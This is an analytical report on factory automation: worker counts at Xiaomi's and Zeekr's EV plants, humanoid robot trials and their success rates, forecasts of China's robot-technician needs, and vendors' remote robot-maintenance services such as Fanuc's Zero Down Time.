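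BMW has spent €650 million on its Munich plant, which has 2,000 robots, but still plans for people to fit the doors, interiors and wiring with help from machines, according to Autocar's *An AI brain and 2000 robots*. Some companies are therefore trying to change the wiring harness. Boming Zhu of Linquan Technology argues in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions that carmakers must rethink the harness's design well before they can automate the line. BMW Group says it has simplified harness installation in the cars it builds at Debrecen, Hungary. Both changes still leave work for people, but a shorter harness with fewer connectors would give a robot fewer chances to make mistakes.

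### Who works at Xiaomi's and Zeekr's plants

Xiaomi told visitors from Gadget Pilipinas that its car plant had a "total automation rate of 91%". In February 2026, Lei Jun said that 600 to 700 robots had made assembly and inspection 100% automated, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). That cannot be true of the whole plant if it needs about 1,000 people a shift. Lei was probably describing body assembly, because Beijing Municipal Government (2025) reports more than 700 robots and full automation of all "critical processes" only for the body shop.

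Visitors' impressions come largely from the body shop. Nikkei Asia's reporter watched robots build body frames there without human help, and Xinhua's *Xiaomi powers EV growth through smart manufacturing* (2025) describes few workers in sight where robot arms join body parts. Nikkei Asia adds that the tour did not show finished cars leaving the line. It reports 1,000 people a shift but does not break the figure down by shop. Some of these people may load nuts at an assembly station, sort panels for the center console, and fold empty parts bins, since those are jobs Xiaomi has chosen for its humanoid robots.

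*We've been inside the Chinese EV factory where robots outnumber people* (Buckley, 2026) gives a better breakdown of the workforce for Zeekr, at a plant that has 1,700 employees and makes more than 300,000 cars a year. About 100 of them work alongside 900 robots in the welding shop, mainly on monitoring and maintenance. More than 800 work in the assembly shop. The remaining 800 or so presumably work in casting, pressing, painting, logistics and offices.

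CarSifu calls the welding shop "unmanned" and gives its automation rate as 100%. Both descriptions are accurate if they refer only to making welds. The shop still has 100 maintenance and monitoring staff, who aren't counted in automation rates, and that is a sizeable number for a shop where nobody does direct production work.

Buckley saw the assembly workers polishing cars, checking the gaps between panels and inspecting the paint, but many of the 800 must also be installing parts. AFP's *Foreign carmakers strive for 'China Speed' to stay in race* (2025) says that Zeekr's workers do "delicate tasks" as well as quality control. Ziyo's *The car of the future* calls the assembly shop fully automated, which contradicts Buckley's headcount.

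| | Xiaomi, Beijing | Zeekr, Ningbo |
|---|---|---|
| Stated automation rate | 91% overall (Gadget Pilipinas) | 100% in welding (CarSifu) |
| Robots | 1,000 in the plant (Nikkei Asia) | 900 in welding (Buckley) |
| People | 1,000 on each of two shifts (Nikkei Asia) | 1,700 (Buckley) or about 2,500 (AFP) |
| Output | About 1,000 cars a day (Nikkei Asia) | More than 300,000 cars a year (Buckley) |

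The two figures for Zeekr's workforce are a year apart. The plant may have cut jobs, or only one of the counts may have included contractors. At 300,000 cars a year, the plant makes 176 cars per employee on the lower figure and 120 on the higher one. Buckley compares it with Nissan's plant in Sunderland, England, which makes roughly as many cars with over 6,000 workers, or about 50 each. Even if the counts differ somewhat, Zeekr uses far fewer workers per car, though about half of its workforce is still in the assembly shop.

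### New models

Carmakers in China replace their models quickly, so automated equipment there has less time to pay for itself. AFP reports that established carmakers often take 48 to 54 months to bring out a new model, compared with 24 to 30 for younger brands and as little as 15 for some Zeekrs. Buyers in China could choose among 2,755 models in April 2025.

Each new body design needs new dies in the press shop and new weld paths in the body shop. CarSifu reports that Zeekr's line has 703 robots and builds six models. If every robot worked on every model, engineers would need to write and maintain about 4,200 robot programs, and a seventh model would add 703 more. They would also have to check that no robot hit the new body or a neighboring robot. Engineers can do much of this work on a computer before the first car arrives, but somebody still has to correct the paths on the real line.

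Zeekr reduces the work by building small and large cars on one common platform. BMW attributes its easy start at Debrecen to virtual planning and to cooperation between new employees and experts from its other factories. The company thus used skill from elsewhere to start production at a plant that did not yet have enough experience.

Adapting final-assembly equipment to even a trivial change can be expensive. Cang Yu of Galaxy General, a Beijing robot maker, told Gasgoo that different carmakers want the label in different places on otherwise identical battery packs. Refitting a line takes so long, Cang says, that the next model change often arrives before the factory has recovered its costs. Cang has an interest in this argument because he sells humanoid robots as the remedy, but it helps explain why manufacturers keep people on this work, since a worker can learn where a new label goes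 in a minute.

### Humanoid robots on trial

In principle, a humanoid robot could replace a worker without requiring the carmaker to rebuild the production line. Carmakers began testing this in earnest in 2025. Zeekr put dozens of robots from the Shenzhen company UBTech to work in areas of its Ningbo plant including final assembly, door assembly and quality inspection, where they sorted and carried parts and practiced precise assembly. China Daily's *UBTECH robots transform production at Zeekr factory* (2025) describes this as collaborative training, so it does not establish that the robots replaced any workers.

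UBTech acknowledges that its robots are less productive than people. One of its earlier robots worked at about 20% of human efficiency, according to Huanqiu. By January 2026, its Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control, the company's chief brand officer said in The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). The company's target for 2027 is 80%.

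Other trials had similar results. Fifteen humanoids from Leju, another Chinese maker, were 2.7 times slower than people at a car-parts plant in Zhejiang, according to AutoPro's *Cái kết bất ngờ khi thử nghiệm 15 robot hình người* (2026). BMW has tested a robot from the American company Figure at its South Carolina plant, where it moves components from containers into trolleys. A BMW manager concedes in Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) that such robots are slower than workers.

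A robot can be faster when the job is narrow enough. On a line for seat-belt components, a G2 robot from PIABOT Robotics cut the time to tap a hole from about 18 seconds to 12.9 at best, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). A purpose-built machine might be faster still.

| Robot and place | Task | Speed compared with a worker |
|---|---|---|
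| UBTech Walker S2, various factories | Stacking boxes, quality control | 30–50% as productive (The Irish Times) |
| Leju, parts plant in Zhejiang | Trial with 15 robots | 2.7 times slower (AutoPro) |
| Figure, BMW in South Carolina | Moving parts into trolleys | Slower (Carscoops) |
| PIABOT G2, seat-belt line | Tapping holes | Up to about 40% faster (from Xinhua's times) |

Xiaomi has published the most about its robots' errors. In March 2026, it reported that two humanoids had loaded self-tapping nuts in its car plant for three hours. They kept to the line's 76-second cycle with a success rate of 90.2%, according to eWeek's *Xiaomi's New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* (2026). TechNode (2026) reports that the rate had reached 98% by July, one percentage point below that of human workers. Two newer tasks, sorting flexible console panels and folding parts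 bins, had a success rate of 90%.

The station repeats the task about 379 times in eight hours. At a 98% success rate, the robot fails between seven and eight times a shift, or about once an hour. Its chance of finishing a shift without a failure is 0.98³⁷⁹, or roughly one in 2,000. Workers with a 99% success rate would fail about four times, but they can usually notice and correct their mistakes.

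How often a person has to help therefore depends on whether the robot can recover by itself. Xiaomi has not made this clear for the 98% figure. Christa notes in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* that the company did not specify the number of cycles, what counted as an error or whether people intervened. Parolari (2026) reports in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* that people still had to intervene in July.

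In November, Xiaomi announced its humanoid robots' first eight-hour shift, at the station for sorting console panels. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reports that the work met the day's production requirements and that the system corrected its own errors. If most corrections succeeded, this was a bigger advance than the rise from 90% to 98%, because a robot can now recover from a failed grasp without calling for help. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) notes doubts about how much autonomy Xiaomi's video of the two robots shows.

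These reports give no figure for the hours between human interventions. According to TechNode (2026), Lei said in March that the mean time between failures was "steadily improving", but without a number, this doesn't show how often people have to intervene.

There is also little information about who looks after the robots. Xiaomi called its first trial an "internship", meaning that it was careful and supervised, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026). At UBTech, a person has to change the Walker's hand when the robot moves to a different kind of task. Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, has worked with car factories since 2024. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, says that its robots in those factories need retraining for every new task. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026) adds that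 they do only simple assembly, and less efficiently than people.

The robots in these trials inspect, carry, sort and load, but none is reported to maintain other machines. The closest reported task is the Walker S2 changing its own battery, which lets it run almost continuously, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. The robots are therefore taking over production work while adding to the number of machines that need repair. A humanoid has more moving joints than a fixed arm, and Xinhua reports that continuous operation strains its components. Xiong Rong of the Zhejiang Humanoid Robot Innovation Center expects wider use to create jobs in maintenance and debugging.

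### A plant with no assembly workers by 2030

In the best-known forecast, the research firm Gartner (2025) predicts that at least one automaker will fully automate vehicle assembly by 2030, and notes that 12 of the world's top 25 automakers are already piloting advanced robotics. CarExpert reports that analysts at Gartner and the German firm Warburg Research also expect a "dark" car factory by about 2030.

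The strongest evidence in the robots' favor is how fast they are improving. Xiaomi's failures at the nut station fell by about four-fifths in four months, and its longest reported run rose from three hours to eight between March and November. Some robots have also moved beyond trials. Gasgoo reports that Galaxy General's robots have replaced people in handling and picking parts at the battery maker CATL since March 2026, and that another robot works on the battery line for a Buick model. If robots keep improving this fast, they will do more in 2030 than their current speed suggests.

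However, the robots have started with the easier jobs. IT之家's *小米机器人首次完成汽车工厂8小时产线级作业验证* (2026) repeats the 2030 forecast but names wiring harnesses and cockpit assembly as two tasks that humanoids are unlikely to master soon. A plant without assembly workers would need robots that can do both at line speed, along with hundreds of other tasks. Wang expects the breakthrough that would make robots generally capable to be at least two or three years away, and possibly ten.

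Few humanoid robots work in factories so far. Makers shipped more than 22,000 worldwide in the first half of 2026, but only 12.8% of them, or about 2,800, went to smart manufacturing, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported by Gasgoo. More than twice as many went to entertainment and performance.

The schedule is also tight. Zeekr built its Ningbo plant in three years. At that pace, a new factory opening at the end of 2030 would have to start construction by the end of 2027. Lou Lingtong, who runs the Chinese robot company Aitu, told Xinhua that companies would spend 2026 to 2028 testing robots in individual processes and would expand their use to several tasks only between 2028 and 2030. A carmaker could avoid this problem by adding humanoids to an existing plant, which is the main reason for giving them a human shape. But it would then have to replace a workforce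 like the 800 people in Zeekr's assembly shop, task by task, while the plant kept producing.

One company with one automated line would fulfill Gartner's prediction, so it is easier to meet than it may seem. A carmaker that designed a simple model for robots, with a short wiring harness and few options, could plausibly do it by 2030. A plant that builds several models in millions of configurations is much less likely to. Gartner expects only 5% of automakers to keep increasing their AI investment strongly by 2029, down from more than 95% in 2025. It also expects automated assembly to create jobs in robot maintenance, so a plant could fulfill the forecast and still have technicians on every shift.

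## The technicians who keep China's automated plants running

Factories in China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, a fifth more than the year before and 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Technicians have to install, program and maintain these robots. The government has published forecasts of how many technicians China will need, but the figures for robots are much better than those for technicians.

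China had 2.027 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, according to The Star's *As China's population falls, 300,000-strong robot army keeps factories humming* (2025). That was about 4.5 times as many as Japan, which has the second-largest stock. Adding the robots installed in 2025 gives 2.38 million at the end of that year, but the true figure is lower because factories also scrap old ones.

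Electronics, car, and metal and machinery companies installed 72% of the new robots, so most went to the same kinds of industry as the best-known dark factories. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the federation expects the Chinese market to grow by 5% to 10% a year through 2029. At that rate, factories would add another 1.6 to 1.8 million robots in four years. Each robot needs maintenance for as long as it runs, so the demand for maintainers depends on the total number of robots in use, while the demand for installers depends on sales.

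### Official estimates of the shortage

The only official figure relating people to robots is an old planning estimate. According to ChinaFile, an American online magazine about China, the industry ministry (MIIT) expected the country to have more than a million industrial robots by 2020 and to need more than 200,000 people to work with them, or about one for every five robots. At that ratio, 2.38 million robots would need about 480,000 people, including both operators and maintainers.

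Other official estimates are far larger because they count many more occupations.

| Official source | Date | Estimate | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ministries, including MIIT | 2017 | 4.5 million too few by 2025 | Everyone in advanced machine tools and robotics |
| Labor ministry, with the workplace app DingTalk | July 2020 | 10 million too few within five years | New technology occupations, including robot operators |
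| Human Resources and Social Security Information Centre | April 2025 | 50 million too few by 2030 | Highly skilled manual workers in all trades |

The 2017 guidelines give a shortage of 4.5 million people in machine tools and robotics for 2025. The ministries counted 4.5 million people in the industry in 2015, predicted that it would need 9 million in 2025, and published the difference as the shortage. They calculated the shortage the same way for all ten industries in the guidelines. The figure is therefore how much the workforce would have to grow over ten years, and it would be a shortage in 2025 only if the workforce had not grown since 2015.

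The 2020 report lists industrial robot operators among the occupations that will be short of workers, but Sixth Tone's *China’s Nascent Tech Sectors Need 10M Workers by 2025, Report Says* (2020) gives no separate figure for them. The estimate of 50 million covers so many trades that it gives little idea of how many robot technicians China lacks.

Pay might be a better guide to scarcity, since employers who can't find technicians should offer them more. ChinaFile quotes a forum user whose first job after training in robotics paid 4,000 yuan ($560) a month. At the 2016 average wage for Chinese factory workers, $3.60 an hour, earning that much would take about 156 hours, roughly a normal month's work. Another user said that acquaintances usually earned 5,000 yuan and that many companies were hiring. Two forum posts are weak evidence, but they suggest that newly trained technicians were not especially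 scarce, though experienced ones may have been.

### What a robot maintainer has to know

In April 2019, China's labor ministry recognized robot operators and robot maintainers as new occupations. Beijing's human resources bureau describes operators as people who assemble, program and adjust robots using control panels and similar devices. Maintainers use tools and measuring instruments to collect data, monitor the equipment's condition and keep it running. An operator's job is therefore closer to a programmer's than to that of the assembly worker the robot replaces.

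Xinhua's *China publishes national standards for two new professions* (2021) reports that the ministry planned to write training syllabi and textbooks for operators, based on their occupational standard. The standard for maintainers dates from 2020. In 2025, the city of Changzhou held a skills contest for employed maintainers. It followed the standard's third level, for senior workers, and was supposed to cover at least 80% of its content. The contest's technical document lists the work as data collection, condition monitoring, fault analysis and diagnosis, repair, and preventive maintenance. Contestants needed strong reasoning, programming skills, a good sense of space and nimble fingers.

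The contest consisted of a one-hour written exam, worth 20% of the total, and a three-hour practical test on a robot. The marks for the practical test show how the organizers weighed the parts of the job:

| Task | Share of practical marks |
|---|---|
| Operation, maintenance and upkeep | 30% |
| Inspecting and diagnosing the mechanical system | 20% |
| Inspecting and diagnosing the electrical system | 20% |
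| Dealing with faults | 20% |
| Data collection and condition monitoring | 10% |

Diagnosis and faults account for 60% of these marks. Monitoring, which factory software already does at plants such as Xiaomi's, accounts for 10%. These weights are Changzhou's own and may differ from those in the national standard. But the equipment list, which includes multimeters and calipers, also suggests a maintainer needs to take measurements at the machine as well as read its data.

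### Training and retraining

Vocational schools responded by adding courses in industrial robots. Two schools offered them in 2013 and 634 did in 2019, according to a Chinese newspaper that ChinaFile cites. Colleges now commonly teach the subject as a three-year program that prepares students for both occupations.

Quality has been harder to achieve. The forum user who started on 4,000 yuan complained that vocational schools rushed through the material and taught things that had little to do with factory work. Zhou Shuopeng, who runs an online school for robotics and artificial intelligence, makes a similar criticism of universities, though he has courses to sell. About 90% of his students are graduate students, laboratory researchers, or people with degrees who already work in automation, so at most a tenth could be assembly workers learning a new trade.

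There is little good evidence that companies turn many assembly workers into robot technicians. Shen Kaikai, who employs about 250 people making parts for diesel generators in Zhejiang province, told ChinaFile that he always retrains workers when a machine replaces them, but for other jobs, such as on a new production line. His local government offers training to companies that upgrade their equipment, but Shen could not justify buying an imported machine. It would cost 4 million yuan, 80 times as much as each of his existing ones, and government support would cover less than 1% of that.

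Shen can keep everyone because he automates slowly and often has trouble hiring. A company that replaced hundreds of assemblers at once would have far fewer maintenance jobs than displaced assemblers. If it installed 100 robots and followed MIIT's ratio, it would need 20 people to work with them.

### How robots changed the workforce

Automation appears to eliminate far more jobs when researchers count workers on one production line than when they count everyone in the company. *Proletarian China*, a history of Chinese labor, describes research at four factories in Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong province, where automation cut the number of workers per line by 67% to 85%. It also cites a study of 299 Guangdong manufacturers that had upgraded their technology and dismissed an average of 96 employees each, or 9.58% of the workforce. The two samples differ, but a gap like this is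 expected because many of a company's employees don't work on the automated lines.

Dongguan reported that 2,698 officially supported upgrading projects had eliminated about 200,000 jobs by early 2017, or about 74 per project. That total may be too high. Local governments set targets for replacing workers with robots, and *Upgrading China Through Automation* finds that most electronics manufacturers overstated what robots could do to get money and recognition from officials. Companies can also lose workers for other reasons. ChinaFile reports that Foxconn's well-known cut of 60,000 jobs seems to have had less to do with robots than with low pay and young people's dislike of factory work.

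Another study of Dongguan reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Automation, firm employment and skill upgrading*, Qin, Xu and colleagues (2022) matched companies that had automated with similar ones that had not, and compared how their employment changed. They found that automation increased employment at every skill level and raised the general level of skill. Both findings could be true if companies dismissed people from the automated lines, won more orders because their costs had fallen, and then hired for other work. However, matching can only account for differences that the researchers can observe. A company that expects more orders may buy robots and hire people for that reason, and the study would then wrongly attribute the new jobs to automation.

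Research on publicly traded companies is less favorable to production workers. *Industrial technological advance and the employment demand for China’s labour force* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found that new technology reduced these companies' demand for labor from 2008 to 2022, mainly for production workers and people with little education. The study measured technological progress in general, so robots may explain only part of the result. *工业机器人应用对劳动力结构的影响研究* (2026) examined robots in listed manufacturers from 2011 to 2019. It also found that robots replaced more work than they created, but the losses fell on workers with mid-level skills, while jobs for the most and least skilled grew.

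That result makes it harder to tell what happened to maintainers. A technician with a vocational diploma could count as either middle-skilled or highly skilled, depending on how the researchers defined the categories. An increase in highly skilled employees could also consist largely of engineers and software developers who don't repair robots.

*Effect of Industrial Robots on Employment in China* associates a 10% increase in robot density, the number of robots relative to workers, with a 1.1% increase in high-tech jobs. If total employment stays the same, the number of high-tech jobs per robot then falls by about 8% (1.011 / 1.10 = 0.919). At the same rate, doubling the number of robots would go with only about 8% more high-tech jobs. This is consistent with each skilled worker looking after more robots, but it is a correlation across industries, and many of the jobs counted have nothing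 to do with maintenance.

In *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024) used surveys that followed Chinese households over time. On average, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots, a typical difference between more and less exposed workers, reduced employment by 7% and hourly earnings by 8%. Earnings would probably not have fallen like this if most displaced operators had moved into better-paid technical work.

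### A permanent trade or a temporary one

These findings could mean that automation replaces many operators with fewer, more skilled maintainers, who will be needed for as long as there are robots. Gao Xudong of Tsinghua University told The Star that China will still need many skilled people, such as robot maintenance technicians. Robots wear out, and having more of them means more faults, even if each one becomes somewhat more reliable.

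The other reading is that technicians are in demand because China is installing so many robots at once and the machines still need a lot of help. Demand would then fall as installation slowed, software got better at diagnosis and other robots learned to do repairs. Diagnosis seems the easier part of the job to automate, since much of it is reasoning from symptoms to causes, which an AI system can do with enough data. Changing a gearbox or tracing a broken cable also takes dexterity. MERICS reports that humanoid robots still lack that dexterity, and that China made only 12,800 of them in 2025, compared with 556,000 industrial robots.

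For now, the new robots are creating technical work. On September 9, 2026, China recognized "embodied intelligence robot technician" as an occupation, according to Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026). Embodied intelligence means AI that acts through a physical body, such as a humanoid robot. But this recognition doesn't show that the work will last, since the government would have had reason to recognize the occupation even if the work lasted only ten years.

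The available data show fairly well that robots reduce the need for people on a production line, and less clearly that skilled employment grows. They can't settle which reading is right, because they don't separate the people who install robots from those who maintain them, and both readings predict more technicians while installations are rising. The studies of listed companies also end in 2019 and 2022, too early to measure how the newest AI affects fault diagnosis.

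The two readings should be easier to tell apart by the end of the decade. If the federation's forecast is right, China will have about 4 million robots at the end of 2029, or somewhat fewer after scrapping, which is roughly twice as many as at the end of 2024. Demand for technicians would shrink only if the number of robots each one can maintain more than doubled in those five years, or if robots took over a good part of the work.

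### Counting maintainers per robot

The number of workers in a plant is a poor measure of how much skill it needs, because assemblers usually far outnumber maintainers. Suppose a factory has 900 assembly workers, 100 robots and 20 maintainers. It automates until it has 100 assembly workers, 900 robots and 100 maintainers. Its workforce has fallen from 920 to 200, but it employs five times as many maintainers as before. Each maintainer now looks after nine robots instead of five, so maintenance has become more efficient, but by much less than the fall in total headcount suggests.

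MIIT's plan allowed one person for every five robots, and Zeekr's welding shop has about 100 people for 900 robots, or one for every nine. The difference doesn't show an improvement over time, because the ministry was planning for the whole country and counted operators, while Zeekr's figure covers one shop of similar robots and includes some staff who only monitor them.

Even the number of maintainers per robot can mislead if one plant runs a single shift and another runs day and night. Maintenance hours per 1,000 hours of robot operation would be a fairer comparison. If Zeekr's 100 people each worked 40 hours a week and the robots ran for 120, the shop would use about 37 hours of labor per 1,000 robot-hours. The robots' actual running time could easily be different, and official Chinese statistics don't seem to record it.

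The hours would also have to include contractors and the equipment vendor's own specialists, wherever they sit.

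## How repair expertise moves to equipment vendors' remote service centers

A remote service center is an office where an equipment vendor monitors and diagnoses machines in its customers' plants over a network. Mainframe computer vendors were supporting users this way by the early 1970s, and makers of flexible manufacturing systems later did the same because their machines were too expensive to stand idle. *Remote Repair, Diagnostics, and Maintenance*, which traces this history, compared the American, Japanese and German machine-tool industries in 2004. At that time, the usual American system did little more than page an engineer if a machine stopped over the weekend, and the engineer had to travel to the plant to fix it.

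Newer remote services give the vendor enough data to find many faults, often before the machine stops. A plant that buys such a service needs less diagnostic skill of its own, but it still needs people who can get to the machine and repair it.

### From the robot to the service center and back

Fanuc's service for robots is called Zero Down Time (ZDT). Each robot's controller measures how hard the motors are working and logs alarms and program changes. According to Fanuc's American subsidiary, a data collector in the customer's plant sends this information to Fanuc's data center, where software searches it for signs of trouble. If the software finds any, it alerts Fanuc's service team and the customer, and recommends ways to confirm and correct the problem.

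| Step | Where it happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording motor torque, alarms and program changes | Plant | Robot controller |
| Gathering the data and sending them out | Plant | Data collector |
| Comparing the data with what a healthy robot should produce | Vendor's data center | Software |
| Judging what the alert means | Service center | Vendor's specialist |
| Confirming the fault at the machine | Plant | Technician |
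| Cutting the power, replacing the part, restarting | Plant | Technician |

GM's technicians still have plenty to do. Dan Grieshaber, then GM's director of global manufacturing integration, said in Automotive News Europe's *GM's smart manufacturing means more robots* (2018) that the plants' maintenance departments get directions back on what to inspect.

Much of the repair work is manual. To replace a reducer, the gearbox in a robot's joint, someone has to cut the power, support the arm so that it can't fall, take out the motor and the old gearbox, and fit the new one. They must then reset the joint's zero position, or the robot will miss the points it used to reach. Safety rules also keep people on site. The *Machine trouble FAQ* from Komatsu, a Japanese machinery maker, requires the customer's safety manager to approve anyone who operates or maintains the company's machining centers, and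 limits electrical work to legally qualified people.

In the Augsburg study, waiting, diagnosis and the search for parts together made up 51% of maintenance and repair downtime. That is a rough estimate of the most time a remote service could save, because the rest of the work needed somebody at the machine.

Spare parts can also be kept outside the plant. Bloomberg's *GM Cuts Down Time with 7,500 Connected Robots* (2017) reports that GM no longer had to store parts at the factory because it could order them when the data showed wear. This saves money as long as the warning comes early enough for the supplier to deliver the part before it is needed.

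### Zero Down Time at General Motors

Fanuc first tried ZDT for 12 months on paint robots at a GM assembly plant, according to the trade magazine Machinery. It launched the system in 2015 with Cisco, which makes networking equipment. GM suited the project well because it had more than 35,000 robots and bought 95% of them from Fanuc, as Efficient Plant reports. Fanuc could therefore monitor nearly all of GM's robots, which also made GM unusually dependent on Fanuc.

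The service grew quickly and later spread to other manufacturers. Fanuc's *ZDT* (2025), a catalogue from November of that year, gives the latest totals.

| Date | Robots connected | Stoppages prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2016 | Thousands, in 27 GM factories (Machinery) | Not stated |
| April 2017 | 7,500 at GM (Bloomberg) | 100 in two years (Bloomberg) |
| August 2018 | More than 13,000, in 54 GM plants (Automotive News Europe) | Not stated |
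| October 2024 | Over 40,000, all customers (Fanuc) | Over 2,000 (Fanuc) |
| July 2025 | Over 40,000, all customers (Fanuc) | Over 4,000 (Fanuc) |

The October 2024 figures come from the catalogue's January edition, which already listed over 40,000 connected Fanuc robots. The number of prevented stoppages therefore roughly doubled in nine months, after nearly a decade of service, while the number of robots stayed about the same. That is about seven prevented stoppages a year for every 100 robots. GM's rate was a little over one a year for every 100 robots, if its connected fleet grew steadily from zero to 7,500 between 2015 and 2017.

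Better software, aging robots or a looser definition of a prevented stoppage could each have raised the rate. When a technician replaces a part after a warning, nobody can know whether it would have failed the following week or lasted another year, and Fanuc doesn't explain in its catalogue how it decides which cases to count. The catalogue also gives no figures for false alarms or for failures that the system missed.

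Estimates of the money saved vary even more. When Fanuc America extended the service to all its customers, it had over 16,000 car-industry robots connected and estimated that ZDT had prevented more than 1,300 hours of interruptions, worth over $40 million, or about $500 a minute. Cisco, promoting the same system, quotes a cost of $15,000 to $50,000 a minute for unplanned downtime at a carmaker, which is 30 to 100 times as much. Cisco is presumably counting stoppages of a whole plant, whereas many robot failures stop only part of a line or leave time to work around the problem.

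### How torque data give weeks of warning

A reducer converts the fast, weak rotation of a robot's motor into the slow, strong movement its joint needs. It takes heavy loads every time the arm starts, stops or changes direction. Fanuc's system can detect trouble in a reducer several weeks before it fails. Fanuc's catalogue mentions analysis of motor torque, or turning force, but doesn't give the formula.

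The controller can work out the torque a motor is producing from the current it draws. It can also calculate how much torque a healthy joint would need for the same movement, given the weight of the arm and its load, the acceleration and the normal friction. The difference between the two is the disturbance torque:

disturbance torque = measured torque − expected torque

In a healthy joint, this difference stays small. As bearings and gear teeth wear, friction changes and the teeth fit more loosely, so the difference grows or fluctuates as the gears turn. ABB's *Data-based robot maintenance* likewise describes using torque and acceleration data to judge gear wear. ABB is a large robot maker that grew out of ASEA, the Swedish company with the unmanned motor-parts cell. This kind of analysis suits factory robots because they repeat the same path thousands of times a week, so this month's torque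 is easy to compare with last month's.

The software uses these differences to score degradation and sends a notice when the score crosses a threshold. If a reducer fails at a score of 100 and wear adds five points a week, a threshold of 80 gives four weeks' notice and a threshold of 90 gives two. The lower threshold leaves more time to order a part, but it also causes more false alarms, because a cold morning, fresh grease or a heavier load can push a healthy reducer past it.

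*Failure Prediction for Robot Reducers by Combining Two Machine Learning Methods* (2019) addresses this trade-off by combining two methods to reduce both false alarms and missed failures. The first method looks for changes in the overall distribution of the readings. Tuning it to suppress false alarms makes it miss slight changes, so a reducer may break without warning. The second method picks up those slight changes but raises many false alarms.

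False alarms become a serious problem when a vendor monitors a large fleet. If 40,000 robots each have six joints, with one reducer per joint, the vendor has 240,000 reducers to check. A weekly test that wrongly flagged only one healthy reducer in 1,000 would produce about 240 false alarms a week. Fanuc's recent figures imply that monitoring prevents only about 50 stoppages a week from faults of every kind, so most alerts would be wrong. Someone who knows the robots well, either at the vendor's office or in the plant, has to work out which alerts are real.

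Fanuc sells ZDT in two versions, so customers have some choice over who analyzes their data. Both versions diagnose faults automatically, but only the cloud version includes analysis by Fanuc's service staff. The on-premises version has no connection to outside networks, so the data stay inside the factory and the plant's own staff have to interpret what it reports. A manufacturer that wants to keep its production data secret therefore needs more expertise on site. ABB tries to ease concerns about secrecy by recording only movement data, not part variants or cycle times. But its data include the ratio of idle time to movement, which could still give some idea of how busy a factory is.

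A few weeks' notice of a reducer failure is about as long as the 30-day runs that Fanuc's machining cells were built for, so a plant could check its reducers before a run and replace any that might not last. But this would not prevent minor stoppages, which don't give weeks of warning.

### What a vendor learns from thousands of machines

The best argument for moving diagnosis to the vendor is that the vendor often sees faults that any one customer rarely sees. If a robot develops a certain fault once in 1,000 years of operation, a plant with 100 robots sees it about once a decade, by which time whoever fixed it before may have retired. A vendor monitoring 40,000 robots sees it about 40 times a year, so its specialists can learn to recognize the early signs, and its designers have good reason to remove the cause.

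Fanuc has more than 2,300 service and support staff and over 280 service locations around the world. Its two core centers in Japan each combine a call center with a store of spare parts. At headquarters, Fanuc displays failed products in a "Learning from Malfunctions Corner", where it teaches its development engineers. A customer's own maintenance department would rarely see enough failures to build a similar collection.

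Smaller manufacturers may benefit most from remote service because they can't afford a specialist for every type of machine. ABB's *Connected Services helps keep KOKI in high gear* describes how one failed welding robot could delay KOKI's deliveries to its just-in-time customers. KOKI often had to make the missing parts by converting another cell, which was slow and risky. ABB's monitoring later detected conditions that could have shut down a robot, and KOKI connected all 60 of its robots to the service. The account is ABB's advertising, but a company with 60 robots has an obvious reason to want this kind of help.

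Vendors save on travel too. The 2004 comparison cites estimates that remote service cuts after-sales costs by 20% to 30%, and that up to half of a service technician's working time can be unproductive. German machine builders had the strongest reason to adopt remote service. Most were mid-sized companies that sold worldwide but had few service centers abroad, and they had to repair defects at their own expense. American vendors could send a technician more cheaply and were slower to change.

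### Toyota and Makino

Toyota had the opposite reaction, even though the technology worked. It used remote diagnosis on flexible manufacturing systems with controllers from Makino, a Japanese machine-tool builder, but an engineer said it did so because it had to. Makino's technology was proprietary and its diagnostic system was complex, so Toyota found it hard to understand the system and build its own expertise in remote diagnosis.

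If a vendor's system diagnoses a fault without revealing how, the customer's staff can restore production but learn little that would help them prevent the next fault. This is a particular problem for a company that relies on its own workers to solve problems, as NUMMI did. Technicians who only carry out instructions also get less practice, so they would lose skill in the same way Bainbridge argued that operators do when they only watch a process.

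The evidence for this case is thin. It rests on one engineer's remark, and the same comparison gives other reasons why Japanese manufacturers had little interest in remote service, including reliable machines and sales packages with 24-hour support. Makino was also beginning to offer monitoring over standard network connections. These make it easier to get data out of the machine, but the customer still has to know what the data mean. The comparison predicted that growing complexity would make companies more dependent on machine makers.

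Some vendors had reason to welcome the shift of repair expertise to their own staff. The comparison quotes a description of American machine-tool makers as preferring the customer to be "a slave to their maintenance policies and prices". Customers can come to rely heavily on vendors, as in chip fabs, where the equipment makers' own service staff do much of the maintenance.

### Losing the connection

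The best-documented failure of a remote service link involved wind turbines, which, like lights-out factories, run with nobody present and rely on distant specialists. On February 24, 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled the KA-SAT satellite service, and the German turbine maker Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines in central Europe, totaling 11 gigawatts of capacity.

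Thousands of Enercon's wind turbines kept running during a satellite outage, although the headline of Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022) suggests they stopped. According to a company statement on the news site Evwind, the turbines switched to automatic mode, in which they could regulate themselves, and the outage affected only communication with Enercon's service department.

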